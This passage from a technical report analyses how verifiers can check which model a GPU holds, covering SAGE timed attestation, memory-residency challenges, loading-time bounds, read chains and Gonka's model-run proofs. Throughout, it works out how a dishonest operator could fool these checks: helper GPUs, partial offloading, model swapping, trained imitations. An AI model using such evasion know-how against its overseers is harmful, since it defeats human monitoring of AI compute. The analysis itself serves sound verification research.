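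A GPU runs many thousands of threads at once, and malicious code could hide in any part of the chip that the checksum left idle. SAGE's kernel (the program it runs on the GPU) therefore occupies the whole chip. It places 2,048 threads on each of the A100's 108 processing units and gives each thread 32 registers, the small storage slots next to the arithmetic circuits. This uses every register, so any extra code has to keep its values in slower memory, where an access takes about 30 cycles instead of 4. While a thread waits 250 to 500 cycles for a read from main memory, it runs further steps of the checksum to keep the arithmetic circuits busy.

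The team also had to make the kernel very fast, so that an attacker could not write a quicker one and use the time saved. NVIDIA publishes little about the A100's machine code, so the researchers worked out the instruction format themselves. They report that their version was about 230% faster than the same code produced with NVIDIA's own tools.

The verifier runs on the host, inside an Intel SGX enclave. It sends each processing unit its own challenge over PCIe and times the combined checksum. An outside party can use Intel's attestation to confirm that the enclave is running the right program. If the GPU passes, it and the enclave agree on a secret key, and from then on the GPU accepts only commands authenticated with that key. SAGE launches the user's program from inside the kernel it has just checked, so an attacker can't take over between the check and the launch.

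An honest run took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the alarm threshold was 0.4964 seconds. When the team added one do-nothing instruction to a 428-instruction program, the minimum time rose to 0.4966 seconds. SAGE could therefore detect a single extra instruction, but with a margin of only 0.2 milliseconds. About 0.5% of honest runs would also set off the alarm, after which the verifier would repeat the check. An operator checking 1,000 GPUs once a minute would see about five false alarms a minute.

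That result came from a version without one of SAGE's main defences, in which the kernel repeatedly rewrites some of its own instructions to show that the code it reads is also the code it runs. The A100 has no command for clearing old instructions from its cache, so the kernel has to be long enough to push them out. The extra length slowed the kernel to 75% of the chip's peak speed and left idle time that an attacker could use. Adding an inner loop raised the speed to 100%, but the verifier then needed between 8 and 39 minutes of ordinary processor time to calculate the correct checksum. The team considered this impractical and suggested that GPU makers could solve the problem. SAGE showed that the method can work on a data-centre GPU, but no tested version combined the full defence with a practical checking time and no idle capacity.

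SAGE is also designed for a different adversary. It protects a machine's owner, or a customer who trusts the cloud company, from a remote hacker who controls the software. Its security depends on the GPU's hardware and firmware, the SGX enclave and the stated hardware configuration all being trustworthy. When a regulator checks an AI company, the company owns the machine and could tamper with any of these. Monfared and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly broken SGX.

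The chip being checked could also get help from an identical A100 nearby, which could compute the checksum and return it in time. The alarm threshold was 2.3 milliseconds above the average run, while a message between machines in the same data centre takes only microseconds. The team proposes shortening the run until the network delay becomes noticeable, but this would also reduce the delay from an extra instruction, which was already hard to detect.

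SAGE's checksum also covers only 524,288 bytes of the A100's 40 GB, so passing it is not evidence of which model is in the rest of memory. A verifier could in principle then use the trusted kernel to hash the weights, without a second deadline.

### GPU checks since SAGE

NVIDIA has since focused on hardware attestation. On its Blackwell chips, confidential computing also encrypts the NVLink connections between GPUs. SAGE's developers had argued for using hardware attestation and timed checks together, since an attacker would then have to defeat both.

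*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses timing differences in a GPU's memory system as a kind of device identity, which a customer can check without special privileges or a vendor's key. Distinguishing one GPU from another of the same type would help a verifier who worries that a neighbouring chip is answering instead. But a customer identifying a rented card has an easier task than a regulator facing an operator who controls the machine and wants to fake the result.

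Monfared and colleagues consider the harder case in which neither the host nor the GPU can be trusted, and they do not try to detect single instructions. They test whether data is in GPU memory and use three probes to measure the GPU's available computing capacity. The first is a proof-of-work puzzle. Finding a solution is partly luck, and about 37% of honest attempts take longer than the average, so the verifier must average many rounds. The second is a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result, so extra processors cannot speed up any one chain. The third multiplies large matrices on the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models.

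These probes check whether the chip's arithmetic units are busy with other work, which a memory challenge leaves open. Monfared and colleagues present the results as indicators of use, not proof. A slow answer suggests that the chip is doing something else, but the delay alone isn't enough to identify what.

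## Why another model cannot be loaded before the deadline

Suppose a chip is running an unapproved model when a challenge arrives, and the prover has put the approved weights somewhere else. If the answer depends on every weight, as a keyed hash over a whole shard does, the chip has to bring all of them in before the deadline. No software can do this faster than the hardware can carry the data:

loading time ≥ size of the data ÷ bandwidth of the slowest link on the route

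Real transfers take longer than this minimum, because each one needs time to start and the software has work of its own to do.

### Moving 70 GB into an H100

This example uses 70 GB of weights, which is all of Llama 2 70B at 8 bits per weight or half of it at 16 bits. The bandwidths are the one-way H100 figures given earlier. NVIDIA's 128 GB/s for PCIe 5 counts both directions, so loading can use only 64 GB/s. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, an independent data sheet, gives the same one-way figure for NVLink.

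| Where the 70 GB is | Bandwidth | Shortest possible time | Compared with HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own HBM | 3,350 GB/s | 21 ms | 1× |
| A neighbouring GPU, over NVLink | 450 GB/s | 0.16 s | 7× |
| Host memory, over PCIe 5 | 64 GB/s | 1.1 s | 52× |
| One fast drive | 14 GB/s | 5 s | 240× |

A prover that has to load the model from a drive needs 5 seconds to do what an honest chip might do in 21 ms, so the verifier has a wide range of deadlines to choose from. The range is much narrower if the prover can copy the model from a neighbouring GPU. If computing the hash slows the honest chip to a third of its reading speed, the chip takes 63 ms, and the copy can arrive in only two and a half times that.

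The chip can hash the approved model's weights as they arrive and discard each piece, so the prover doesn't have to remove the unapproved model from memory to make room.

The times for host memory and the drive also assume a single route into the chip. A prover with several drives can read them in parallel until PCIe becomes the limit, at 1.1 s. *Semi-Persistence* (2026), which describes a system from the data company Snowflake for switching quickly between models, gets around that limit by splitting the weights among several GPUs. Each GPU pulls its part from host memory over its own PCIe connection, then sends it to the target GPU over NVLink. For a model on one GPU, this restored the weights about 3.7 times as fast as the best PCIe-only arrangement. A similar gain in the example would cut 1.1 s to about 0.3 s. The chip can receive at most 450 GB/s over NVLink plus 64 GB/s over PCIe, so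 70 GB of uncompressed weights takes at least 0.14 s. If the weights are compressed by 30%, the neighbour's copy can arrive in 0.11 s.

A more troublesome option for the verifier is a prover who moves only part of the approved weights away. The chip can fetch the missing part while it hashes the rest. In the 21 ms that an honest chip needs to read 70 GB from HBM, 9.4 GB can arrive over NVLink. A prover could therefore keep 13% of the shard on a neighbour, finish as quickly as an honest chip, and use the freed space for an 18-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. In general:

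data the prover can keep elsewhere ≤ link bandwidth × deadline

With a deadline of 50 ms, a chip could load 22.5 GB over NVLink, 3.2 GB over PCIe or 0.7 GB from one drive. A challenge over the whole shard can show that most of it was already on the chip, but exactly how much depends on the deadline and the links.

### How fast real systems load models

Ordinary software loads models far more slowly than these limits allow. The vLLM project estimates that reloading a model on demand takes 30 to more than 100 seconds. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured cold starts, the time from loading a model from disk to its first reply, at about 50 seconds for models under 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for models of around 70 billion, and 300 seconds for models above 400 billion.

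A verifier should not count on delays like these, because a cheat can skip much of the work. When Yuan and colleagues started a 30-billion-parameter model in vLLM, the program spent 26 seconds launching processes, 58 seconds setting up the model and loading its weights, and 23 seconds on final preparations such as compiling code. A cheat who only needs to answer a question about the weights can skip the launching and compiling. Loading can also be far faster. According to *JointServe* (2026), the default way of reloading a 15.2 GB model from a drive takes 67.76 seconds, while copying the same weights from host memory at 24 GB/s takes 0.63 seconds.

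*FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured loading times on NVIDIA's GB300, a rack of 72 GPUs, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model of 1.6 trillion parameters split over four GPUs at 217 GB each. The link from the processor could have delivered each GPU's share in about 1.2 seconds. Standard loaders took 45 to 67 seconds even when the file was already in host memory, so the link was idle more than 97% of the time. The loaders were slow because they copied tens of thousands of separate pieces, and small copies transfer data at a lower rate. In a test between two GPUs, a 1 MB copy reached 47 GB/s, while copies above 2 GB reached 826 GB/s.

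Zhu and colleagues put the weights into one continuous block. Each 217 GB shard then reached its GPU from host memory in 2.1 seconds, including the time to prepare that memory for the transfer. Copying a shard from a GPU elsewhere in the rack took 0.30 seconds, about a quarter longer than the 0.24-second minimum at NVLink's specified one-way speed of 900 GB/s on this system. An honest GB300 chip, whose HBM runs at 8 TB/s, could read its shard in 27 ms.

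Loading a model from other machines can also be fast. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes moving the weights of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, from 256 training GPUs to 128 serving GPUs over a network in 1.2 seconds. Earlier systems needed 10 to 100 seconds for models of similar size.

Companies have good commercial reasons to keep speeding this up, since a GPU that switches quickly between models spends less time idle. Snowflake keeps the weights in host memory and reports 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to remove a single-GPU model and bring it back, and 1.75 to 7 seconds for models on several GPUs. *WarmServe* (2025) prepares models on GPUs before users ask for them, which cut the wait for Llama 2 70B's first token from 40.29 seconds to 0.67. *Talaria* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) switched among three models of more than 100 billion parameters on one eight-GPU server, with a median switch time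 of 1.5 seconds when the weights were in host memory.

Meng and colleagues reduced the median switch time to 106 ms when the next model's weights were already in spare HBM. No deadline can detect this kind of switch, because both models are already on the chip.

Each of these faster systems can load at least some large models in under ten seconds, a deadline that would have seemed strict judging by the loading times of ordinary software. A verifier therefore has to set the deadline from the specifications of the links and assume that the prover's software is excellent.

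### Fetching only the bytes asked for

So far the challenge has covered the whole shard. Many designs instead check only a few random positions, so a prover can answer without loading the model. It can leave the weights in host memory and fetch the requested bytes when the challenge arrives. Three hundred 4 KB blocks cross PCIe in about 19 microseconds. Even from a single drive, the transfer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, plus the drive's own delay. Either transfer would easily meet a 50 ms deadline.

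For small amounts of data, latency has to be part of the calculation:

response time ≈ latency + size ÷ bandwidth

With a latency of 1 microsecond and a bandwidth of 64 GB/s, latency and transfer time are equal for a 64 KB transfer. For smaller transfers, latency accounts for most of the wait. A spot check of a few blocks therefore needs a deadline based on latency, and the verifier must detect a delay of about a microsecond instead of the one-second delay that a full load over PCIe would cause.

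*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the working draft on agreements between rival states, collects published access times for this case. Reading from a server's own DRAM, the ordinary memory beside its processor, takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds. The fastest way to read another server's memory is remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the network card reads it without involving the other server's processor. An RDMA round trip takes 1 to 2 microseconds, and reading from an especially fast drive takes 3 to 6. The draft compares these delays with the timing noise of the connection between the network card and the rest of the server, citing a benchmark in which 99.9% of transfers were within 80 nanoseconds. It concludes that the remote delay is about ten times the noise.

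That margin depends on placing the verifier's timer right at the server's network connection and having the server answer through software that bypasses the operating system and constantly checks for messages. Otherwise, the timing noise is larger.

The figures are also for ordinary DRAM. Manjunath and Ramachandra M measured 353 nanoseconds for the H100's HBM, and a remote read takes only about three to six times as long. The request also has to cross PCIe to reach the GPU, which adds about the same delay for an honest prover and a dishonest one but can add noise.

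The tenfold margin is calculated from separate measurements. According to the draft, no known experiment had shown the difference over a network. The draft lists as open work the basic measurements of how quickly different memories respond when the timer is at the server's transceiver, behind a few switches, or at a PCIe port inside the machine.

### Chains of dependent reads

Asking for more positions does little to widen a microsecond gap. If the verifier names 300 positions at once, the prover can request all 300 together and wait for roughly one delay. The delays add up only if the prover can't learn each position until it has the data from the previous one.

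The chip starts with the nonce as its state, s₀. At each step it works out a position from the current state, reads the data there, and mixes the data into the state:

pᵢ = f(sᵢ₋₁)

sᵢ = g(sᵢ₋₁, data at pᵢ)

After n steps the chip returns the final state. Each read can't begin until the previous one has finished, so the total time is at least n times the latency of one read. By the working draft's figures, a million reads take roughly 0.1 to 0.2 seconds in local DRAM and 1 to 2 seconds over RDMA. A verifier could notice that difference over an ordinary internet connection. On an H100, the local time would be about 0.35 seconds.

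The state must depend on the nonce at every step. If the next position depended only on the data at the current one, the prover could compute in advance where each starting point leads after a thousand steps and skip nearly all the reading.

The verifier can also use a chain to catch a prover who has moved only part of the data away. Suppose a remote read takes 1.5 microseconds and 10% of the data is remote. A million reads then take about 0.12 seconds longer than the 0.35 seconds an honest prover needs. With 1% remote, the extra time is 12 ms, which is still measurable if an honest prover's time varies little enough.

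This assumes that the chip spends its time waiting for memory, which takes some care to ensure on a GPU. Condrey's proof uses the same kind of chain, with cryptographic hashes between the reads. Each step makes eight dependent reads and one write, and computes 20 hashes. A step took 82 microseconds on an H100. Nine accesses to HBM should take only about 3 microseconds, so nearly all of the time evidently went into computing on a single slow thread. Moving every access to remote memory would have lengthened the step by only about 13%. For a GPU, the verifier needs a much faster way of mixing the state, such as a few multiplications and bit operations, with a cryptographic hash only at the end.

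A bigger difficulty is that the data may be stored next to a processor that can follow the chain itself. An ordinary server processor reads its own DRAM in 70 to 200 nanoseconds, faster than an H100 reads HBM. A prover with the approved weights in host memory can send the nonce to that processor, use it to make all million reads, and return the answer before a GPU holding the weights in HBM would have finished.

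A GPU's advantage over an ordinary processor is its memory bandwidth, which the verifier can exploit by asking for many chains at once. In the ideal case, an H100 could run about 18,000 chains of 64-byte reads in parallel before its HBM bandwidth became the limit. The processor's memory would reach its limit with far fewer. On the GB300, Zhu and colleagues measured about 500 GB/s for the memory attached to each processor, a sixteenth of what each GPU's HBM can deliver. Monfared and colleagues' GPU challenge also spreads a batch of calculations over many parallel threads. With enough chains, an ordinary processor can't answer as fast as the GPU, but another GPU of the same type can.

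### When another chip answers

A second GPU that holds the approved model can make every read in its own HBM at full speed and answer for a chip that doesn't hold it. Forwarding the nonce and returning the answer adds one round trip of a microsecond or two, whether the chain has ten reads or a million. A longer challenge makes this delay harder to detect, because the normal variation in response time grows with the length of the challenge. If an honest answer takes 0.35 seconds and varies by a tenth of a percent, the variation is 350 microseconds, far more than the added delay.

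Challenging all the chips at once, each with its own nonce, stops a helper only if one challenge uses nearly all of a chip's capacity. A hash over the whole shard may not meet that condition, even though it reads 70 GB. The helper can read each weight once and feed it into two hashes with different nonces, just as a chip serving many users applies each weight to a whole batch of requests. If reading is the slow part, the second answer takes almost no extra time. Dependent chains are harder to combine because different nonces lead to different positions. A helper answering for two chips would then need about twice as long, so it would miss a deadline set below twice the time needed for one answer.

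Challenging every chip at the same moment forces them all to interrupt their normal work. The verifier also has to know about every chip, because one that the prover never declared would not be challenged and could help another chip answer.

Simultaneous challenges can also slow a prover who fetches weights from one stored copy. Zhu and colleagues found that when eight GPUs copied the 217 GB shard from a single GPU at once, each received only 105 GB/s and the copying took 2.1 seconds. But when each GPU passed the data on to the next in a line, all eight had the shard in 0.30 seconds. A prover could do the same, so the verifier shouldn't rely on congestion. That leaves the difference in speed between NVLink and HBM, which was a factor of about eleven in this test.

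Another approach is to disconnect the helper. According to the working draft, a check on whether memory is full depends on ruling out RDMA, either by response time or by physically disconnecting the machine. Unplugging a server from everything except the verifier's line cuts off any helper outside the server. But the other GPUs in the server are still connected through NVLink, and a model that uses tensor parallelism can't run without that link.

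Slowing a link stops bulk fetching but hardly affects a helper. Over a connection of one megabit per second, transferring 70 GB would take more than six days, while sending a 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte answer would take half a millisecond. To keep out a helper, the verifier has to block the connection completely or monitor its traffic. The working draft's design groups perhaps a few hundred accelerators into a pod, allows traffic in and out only over monitored links, and requires the prover to account for that traffic afterwards. This monitoring would record a nonce forwarded out of the pod but not one forwarded within it.

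The verifier can also use the speed of light to limit how far away the answering chip can be. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 metres per microsecond, and no equipment can make it travel faster, so an answer that arrives t microseconds after the question came from at most 100 × t metres of fibre away. If the timing is uncertain by 80 nanoseconds, the distance is uncertain by 8 metres, which would be good enough to exclude a helper in another building. A chip two metres away in the same rack adds only 20 nanoseconds of travel, which is less than the timing uncertainty. But forwarding through network cards or NVLink takes around a microsecond, so the verifier would detect that helper from the forwarding delay.

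Timing can bound the prover's distance tightly only if the calculation is short. If an honest answer takes 21 ms and varies by 1%, the uncertainty of 0.2 ms corresponds to about 20 km of fibre. The verifier can deal with this by splitting the challenge into many small exchanges, each with a few dependent reads, and sending each new nonce only after the previous answer has arrived. Jakobsson and Johansson did something similar on phones, where a helper had to receive every new seed over Wi-Fi. Over 10,000 exchanges, forwarding the challenges to a helper adds 10 to 20 ms in total. Random noise of 80 nanoseconds per exchange partly cancels out and adds only about 8 microseconds, provided the noise is independent between exchanges.

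The verifier's timer has to be close to the chips for the exchanges to be this precise. The draft's author expects that one probe for each group of NVLink-connected chips would cost far less than the hardware it monitors. On a GB300, that group is a whole rack of 72 GPUs. A probe at the edge of the rack could show that the answer came from inside, but it would have to detect a single hop over NVLink to show which GPU produced it. If it can't, the verifier has to challenge the whole rack at once or give each GPU different data to hold.

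## Challenges that need the whole model to answer

A spot check of 300 blocks leaves nearly all of a large model unread, so it will usually miss an edit to a few hundred weights. The verifier can instead ask a question whose answer depends on every weight. The chip can either compute a keyed hash of its whole shard or run the model on an input derived from the nonce and return the numerical output.

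### A keyed hash over all the weights

SHA-256 works through its input in order, so hashing a 70 GB shard as one file would leave almost all of a GPU idle. To use the whole chip, the prover divides the shard into many thousands of pieces, hashes each piece with the nonce in front of it, and then hashes the results into one 32-byte answer. Hashing involves no rounding, so every chip that hashes the same bytes in the same layout gets the same answer.

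The deadline depends on the hash function. SHA-256 takes roughly 30 to 40 simple operations per byte, and an H100 can do about 15 trillion integer operations a second, so hashing a 70 GB shard would take around 150 ms or more. A copy of the shard can arrive from a neighbouring GPU in 160 ms, so the honest chip has almost no head start over one that has to fetch the shard. A polynomial hash, similar to the one Gligor and Woo analysed, needs only a few multiplications and additions per word. In principle it could finish in little more than the 21 ms the chip needs to read the shard.

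Dividing the work also helps a cheating prover. A neighbouring chip that holds some of the pieces can hash them and send back only 32 bytes for each, so the speed of the link no longer limits how much data the prover can keep elsewhere. Challenging every chip at once does not fully solve this. In an eight-GPU server, seven chips with enough spare memory could share the eighth chip's work and finish only 14% late, so the deadline would have to leave less slack than that.

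To check the answer, the verifier needs a copy of the weights or a stock of answers prepared while it had one. A Merkle root is not enough, because nobody can compute a keyed hash of data they don't have. A regulator testing a model before approval could draw 10,000 nonces for each chip, compute the answers, and then give the model back. At 64 bytes per nonce-answer pair, the list would take up 640 KB per chip and last about a week at one challenge a minute. The regulator would have to keep the list secret and use each nonce only once.

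### A run of the model

In the other method, the nonce seeds a string of random tokens or vectors, which the chip passes through every layer of the model. The chip returns numbers from the final layer rather than the word the model would choose, because two different models often choose the same word. In an ordinary dense model, processing each token uses every weight in every layer.

For Llama 2 70B at 8 bits on an H100, the arithmetic takes about 70 microseconds per token at the chip's peak speed. Reading the weights takes 21 ms, long enough for the chip to do the arithmetic for about 300 tokens. A short run therefore takes an honest prover about as long as a fast hash.

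Longer runs are weaker evidence that the weights were already in HBM. The chip uses the layers in order, so a prover can fetch later layers while the chip is still computing earlier ones. In a run of about 2,200 tokens, the arithmetic takes long enough for all the weights to arrive over NVLink. In a run of about 16,000 tokens, they can arrive from host memory over PCIe. A verifier needs a long run to measure computing power, but the prover can pass one at nearly full speed even if none of the weights were in HBM at the start.

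| | Keyed hash | Model run |
|---|---|---|
| Least time on an H100 holding 70 GB | 21 ms, more with a slow hash | 21 ms for up to 300 tokens |
| What the verifier needs | The weights, or answers computed earlier | The same, and GPUs to run the model |
| Comparison of answers | Exact | Within a tolerance |
| Model spread over several chips | Each chip answers for its own shard | The group gives one joint answer |
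| Edit to a few weights | Changes the answer, unless the prover kept the old values | May disappear in the rounding |
| Arithmetic units | Hardly tested | Tested |

A joint answer is convenient because the verifier doesn't need to know how the operator divided the model. But it shows only that the group of chips as a whole had the weights. If one chip is running something else, another can do that chip's part of the calculation.

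### Gonka's Sprints

Gonka, a decentralised network, uses model runs as challenges on a commercial scale. Independent hosts offer their GPUs to run open models for paying users and earn cryptocurrency in return. Nobody vouches for the hardware, so each host must prove how much computing power it has. Nearly all public information about the design comes from Gonka's developers and contributors, who have an interest in its success.

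Liberman's *Decentralized AI*, the project's white paper, calls the proof a Sprint. It is a contest that all hosts start at the same time and that lasts about ten minutes. The result sets each host's weight (unrelated to model weights), which is its share of the votes, the work and the rewards. According to Gonka's *Architecture*, the cycle lasts 17,280 blockchain blocks, or about 24 hours.

Every Sprint begins with a shared random seed. Each host commits to its contribution before anyone reveals theirs. The white paper combines this with threshold cryptography, in which a minimum number of hosts must pool their pieces of a secret to produce the seed. This is meant to prevent any small group from learning the seed and starting to compute before the rest.

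In the original design, the seed generated an entire model with random weights. The white paper describes one with 2.3 billion parameters. Gadaev, Liberman and colleagues, in *Transformer-Based Proof-of-Work*, give a formal version with 5.5 billion. A host then tried one nonce after another:

1. It combined the nonce with the shared seed and a number derived from its own public key, which made another host's results useless to it.
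2. It turned the result into an input and ran the model.
3. It shuffled the coordinates of the last output vector in an order that depended on the nonce, so that finding one good input gave no clue to the next.
4. It kept the nonce if the shuffled vector was close enough to a target vector.

About one nonce in 900 succeeded, so a host with 100 successes had probably run the model about 90,000 times. Other hosts rebuilt the model from the seed and reran it on only the successful nonces, which took about 1/900 of the work.

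This measured computing power, but it could not show which model a host was serving, because the Sprint used 5.5 billion random weights (11 GB at 16 bits) that were generated only when it began. A host could do well in the Sprint and then answer paid requests with a smaller, cheaper model, a fraud that Liberman lists among the risks. To guard against this, the network had other hosts recheck a random sample of the paid work and took away a cheat's rewards for the whole cycle.

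### One model for the proof and the paid work

According to Gonka's *Announcements* (2026), an upgrade on 29 January 2026 built the proof into vLLM, so a host could now switch from paid work to the proof without unloading anything. From 1 February, the network based hosts' weights on this new proof and accepted only hosts serving Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, in an 8-bit format.

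The host now stores its own output vectors and puts only their count and a root hash on the blockchain. Other hosts recompute a sample of the vectors and compare the results. Every host used to check every other host, but since an upgrade on 18 February, each has had a fixed random set of checkers.

The network has since moved to several models. Gonka's *Multi-Model PoC* lists three that count towards the proof: MiniMax-M2.7, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and GLM-5.3-Flash. A host that doesn't run a particular model can delegate its vote on that model's proofs to a host that does.

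The change gives hosts a reason to keep the approved model loaded. Their income now depends on how fast they run the model that customers pay for, so they need its weights and good software for it anyway. The change also cut the weight of a 40 GB A100 by 87% from one cycle to the next, and that of an H100 by 31%. A B200's weight went from 74% above the H100's to about the same. Gonka attributes the new ratios to measured speed on this model. Limited memory probably contributed to the A100's drop, since the model's weights alone fill six 40 GB cards.

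The change reduces the incentive to swap models more than it reduces the opportunity. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, the team said the proof now starts within 5 seconds, but good software can load a large model in that time, as the loading times above show. The main proof also comes at a known block. Gonka's *Kimi K2.6 Bootstrap* says that for the 500 blocks before it, about 45 minutes, the network runs no other proofs so that hosts can safely change models.

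Between regular proofs, Gonka runs confirmation proofs at random times. According to Gonka, a host that confirms half of its claimed capacity or less loses its reward for the cycle. The current version, v0.2.16, went live on 7 October 2026 and added a challenge for a single host. An approved challenger can make a host stop its paid work and run the proof at full capacity until the next regular proof (Gonka, *Announcements*, 2026). The challenger puts up a payment, which the host keeps if it passes. Gonka added this challenge because its checks on paid work are weak when a host gets few requests.

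None of these proofs is strictly a timed memory challenge, because the network counts how many runs a host completes over a period rather than setting a millisecond deadline for each answer. GLM-5.3-Flash's proof uses inputs of 1,024 tokens. For a dense model the size of Llama 2 70B, a batch of 16 would take long enough to compute that the weights could load from host memory in the meantime without slowing the host. A high count is therefore good evidence that the host can run the model fast, but weak evidence that the model was already in HBM.

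The scheme also depends on hosts doing their share of the checking. In late January 2026, shortly before the switch, hosts with about 48% of the total weight did little or none. In July, Gonka disclosed a flaw that let a host inflate its weight by submitting replicated work, and found one host already using it. The developers released a first fix immediately and a permanent one in the 23 July upgrade.

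### Rounding and the tolerance

Two chips can correctly run the same model on the same input and get different numbers. A chip keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers matters. Suppose it keeps four digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds away each 0.4 and gets 1,000. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1,001. A GPU divides long sums among thousands of threads, and the order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of chips sharing the model. The differences build up from layer to layer. Hashing the outputs would make even the smallest difference look like a completely wrong answer.

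One solution is to make every chip do the arithmetic in the same order. *Verde* (2025), a system for settling disputes between providers who report different results for the same program, aims for results that match to the last bit across different hardware. It needs exact matches because its referee finds the single operation where the results diverge and recomputes only that. In a timed check, however, a fixed order may prevent a chip from using its fastest routines, and if honest chips answer more slowly, a cheat has more time to answer too.

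Gonka accepts small differences instead. Gonka's *Validate ML Node Deployment* describes a test with two steps. The checker recomputes each vector and counts a mismatch if the distance between the two versions exceeds a limit. It then asks how likely the observed number of mismatches would be for an honest host. With k mismatches among n vectors and an expected mismatch rate p, this probability is

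P(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and rate p

The host fails if the probability is below a chosen threshold. Gadaev and colleagues suggested an expected mismatch rate of one in 100,000 or one in a million for the original random model. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the network set the rate at one in ten in September 2026, with a distance limit of 0.44 and a probability threshold of 0.05. A host can then have 116 mismatches among 1,000 vectors and still pass.

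The distance limit is also generous. If the vectors have length 1, as in the original design, a distance of 0.44 lets them point up to 25 degrees apart. Two unrelated vectors are typically about 90 degrees apart. A verifier who controls the hardware could set narrower limits by recomputing the answers on the same type of chip, with the same software and the same division into shards. Gonka can't require this, because its hosts use many kinds of GPU.

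A tolerance lets a challenge that runs the model accept a repackaged copy, which a keyed hash of the original file can't do because the stored bytes are different. In August 2026, for example, Gonka began to let hosts serve DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a repackaged 4-bit format that runs faster on newer chips, and described its precision as unchanged.

### Models that use only some of their weights

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router sends each token to a few experts and skips the rest. Qwen3-235B has 128 experts in each of its 94 layers and uses 8 of them per token, so a run on a single token leaves about 94% of the experts untouched. If the router spread tokens evenly and independently, the share of experts still unused after T tokens would be

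(1 − 8/128)^T

After 100 tokens, about 19 of the model's 12,032 experts would still be unused. After 200, there would probably be none.

Real routers do not spread tokens evenly across experts, and random inputs are very unlike the text the routers were trained on. If the router picks an expert a hundred times less often than average, the verifier needs about 4,800 tokens for a 95% chance of reaching that expert at least once. The verifier therefore has to measure expert coverage separately for each model.

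Even when a run reaches an expert, the answer may barely depend on it. Suppose a prover deletes the rarely used experts and skips them when the router selects them. If this pushes only 5% of the answers past the distance limit, and the test allows 10%, the prover will almost always pass and can use the freed memory for something else.

The verifier could close this gap by using the nonce instead of the router to assign tokens to experts. Every expert would then get an equal share of the work. The outputs would be meaningless as text, but the verifier could still recompute them. A keyed hash avoids the problem because it reads every expert once, whether or not the router would pick it.

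### Imitations that come close

A cheat can also try to stay within the tolerance with a smaller model, most obviously a lower-precision copy. Rounding an 8-bit model to 4 bits frees half its memory, and the outputs often remain similar because designers of these formats aim to preserve the model's behavior.

TOPLOC, a method published in January 2025, shows that a model run can detect such changes if the comparison is fine enough. The provider records the largest values in the model's last layer as it generates text and compresses them into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier recomputes these values and checks whether they agree closely enough. In the developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the provider and the verifier used different types of GPU. It needs no deadline because it checks finished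 work.

These tests used ordinary substitutes, but a prover could train a small model specifically to reproduce the large one's outputs on challenge inputs. The recipe for turning a nonce into an input is public, so the prover can generate as much training data as it likes. How small such an imitation could be is an open question and depends heavily on the tolerance.

Under the GLM-5.3-Flash settings, an imitation that exceeds the distance limit on 15% of inputs would fail about 69% of the time in a test of 200 vectors and almost always in a test of 1,000. One that exceeds it on 9% would usually pass both tests, and testing more vectors would make it more likely to pass. To catch it, the verifier would have to lower the expected mismatch rate or the distance limit, and either change would fail more honest hosts whose chips round differently.

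## Challenges on a reserved block of memory

To check a hash or a run of the whole model, the verifier needs all the weights or stored answers computed from them. It can reduce the work by fixing a smaller region of memory in advance and asking only about that region. The region can be either the shard the chip already holds or a reserved block of random numbers.

A correct and timely answer about the shard shows that the chip held that part of the approved model, but doesn't limit what else it held. A reserved block limits the space left for anything else, so if the block takes up 60 GB of an 80 GB chip, everything else has to fit into 20 GB. The answer about the block would be the same whichever model occupied those 20 GB, so the verifier also has to challenge the weights to identify the model.

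A verifier that uses a reserved block doesn't need the prover's weights or any tolerance for rounding. It doesn't need to store the block either, because it can expand a secret 32-byte seed into 60 GB of random numbers, send the prover the numbers but not the seed, and regenerate them whenever it needs to compute an answer. The prover can't do the same without the seed. Sending 60 GB over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes eight minutes, though, and sending different blocks to 1,000 chips would take five and a half days.

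### The residency test on an H100

Monfared and colleagues tested their challenge round with a 60 GB block on an H100. Before the first challenge, the GPU returns a hash of the random data so the verifier can confirm that the data arrived intact. Each later challenge comes at a random time within two minutes of the previous one, with every moment equally likely, so there is one challenge a minute on average.

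In the design, the network card writes the nonces directly into the GPU's memory, bypassing the server's processor. The GPU first combines the whole block with a pseudo-random mask, which it computes from the nonce using BLAKE2b, a fast hash function. It then runs many copies of Argon2id in parallel, each with 1 MiB of working memory. The result of each step determines where the next one reads, so the GPU can't fetch the data ahead of time. Finally, it returns a single 32-byte digest of all the results.

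The experiment ran on Google's cloud and sent challenges and answers over its ordinary internal network. In some runs the block was in HBM, and in others it was in host memory, which the GPU had to read over PCIe. Across 550 measurements, the response times in the two cases differed by more than 350 ms. That is over a thousand times *SAGE*'s 0.2 ms margin, and far longer than typical delays inside a cloud network. The gap was still clear when the team ran the test remotely, and when the GPU had read through the block shortly beforehand, which made its answers faster.

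Monfared and colleagues present these results as indicators of how a GPU is being used, not as cryptographic proof. They set no formal deadline and did not estimate how often the test would accuse an honest operator or miss a cheat. Even if a deadline had sorted all 550 measurements correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.5%, about the same as *SAGE*'s false-alarm rate.

### Cheats that the experiment did not try

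The experiment compared a block entirely in HBM with one entirely in host memory. A cheat who wants room for a small model would move only part of the block to host memory, so the delay would be shorter. If the delay is proportional to the amount moved, moving 1 GB of the 60 GB would add about 6 ms.

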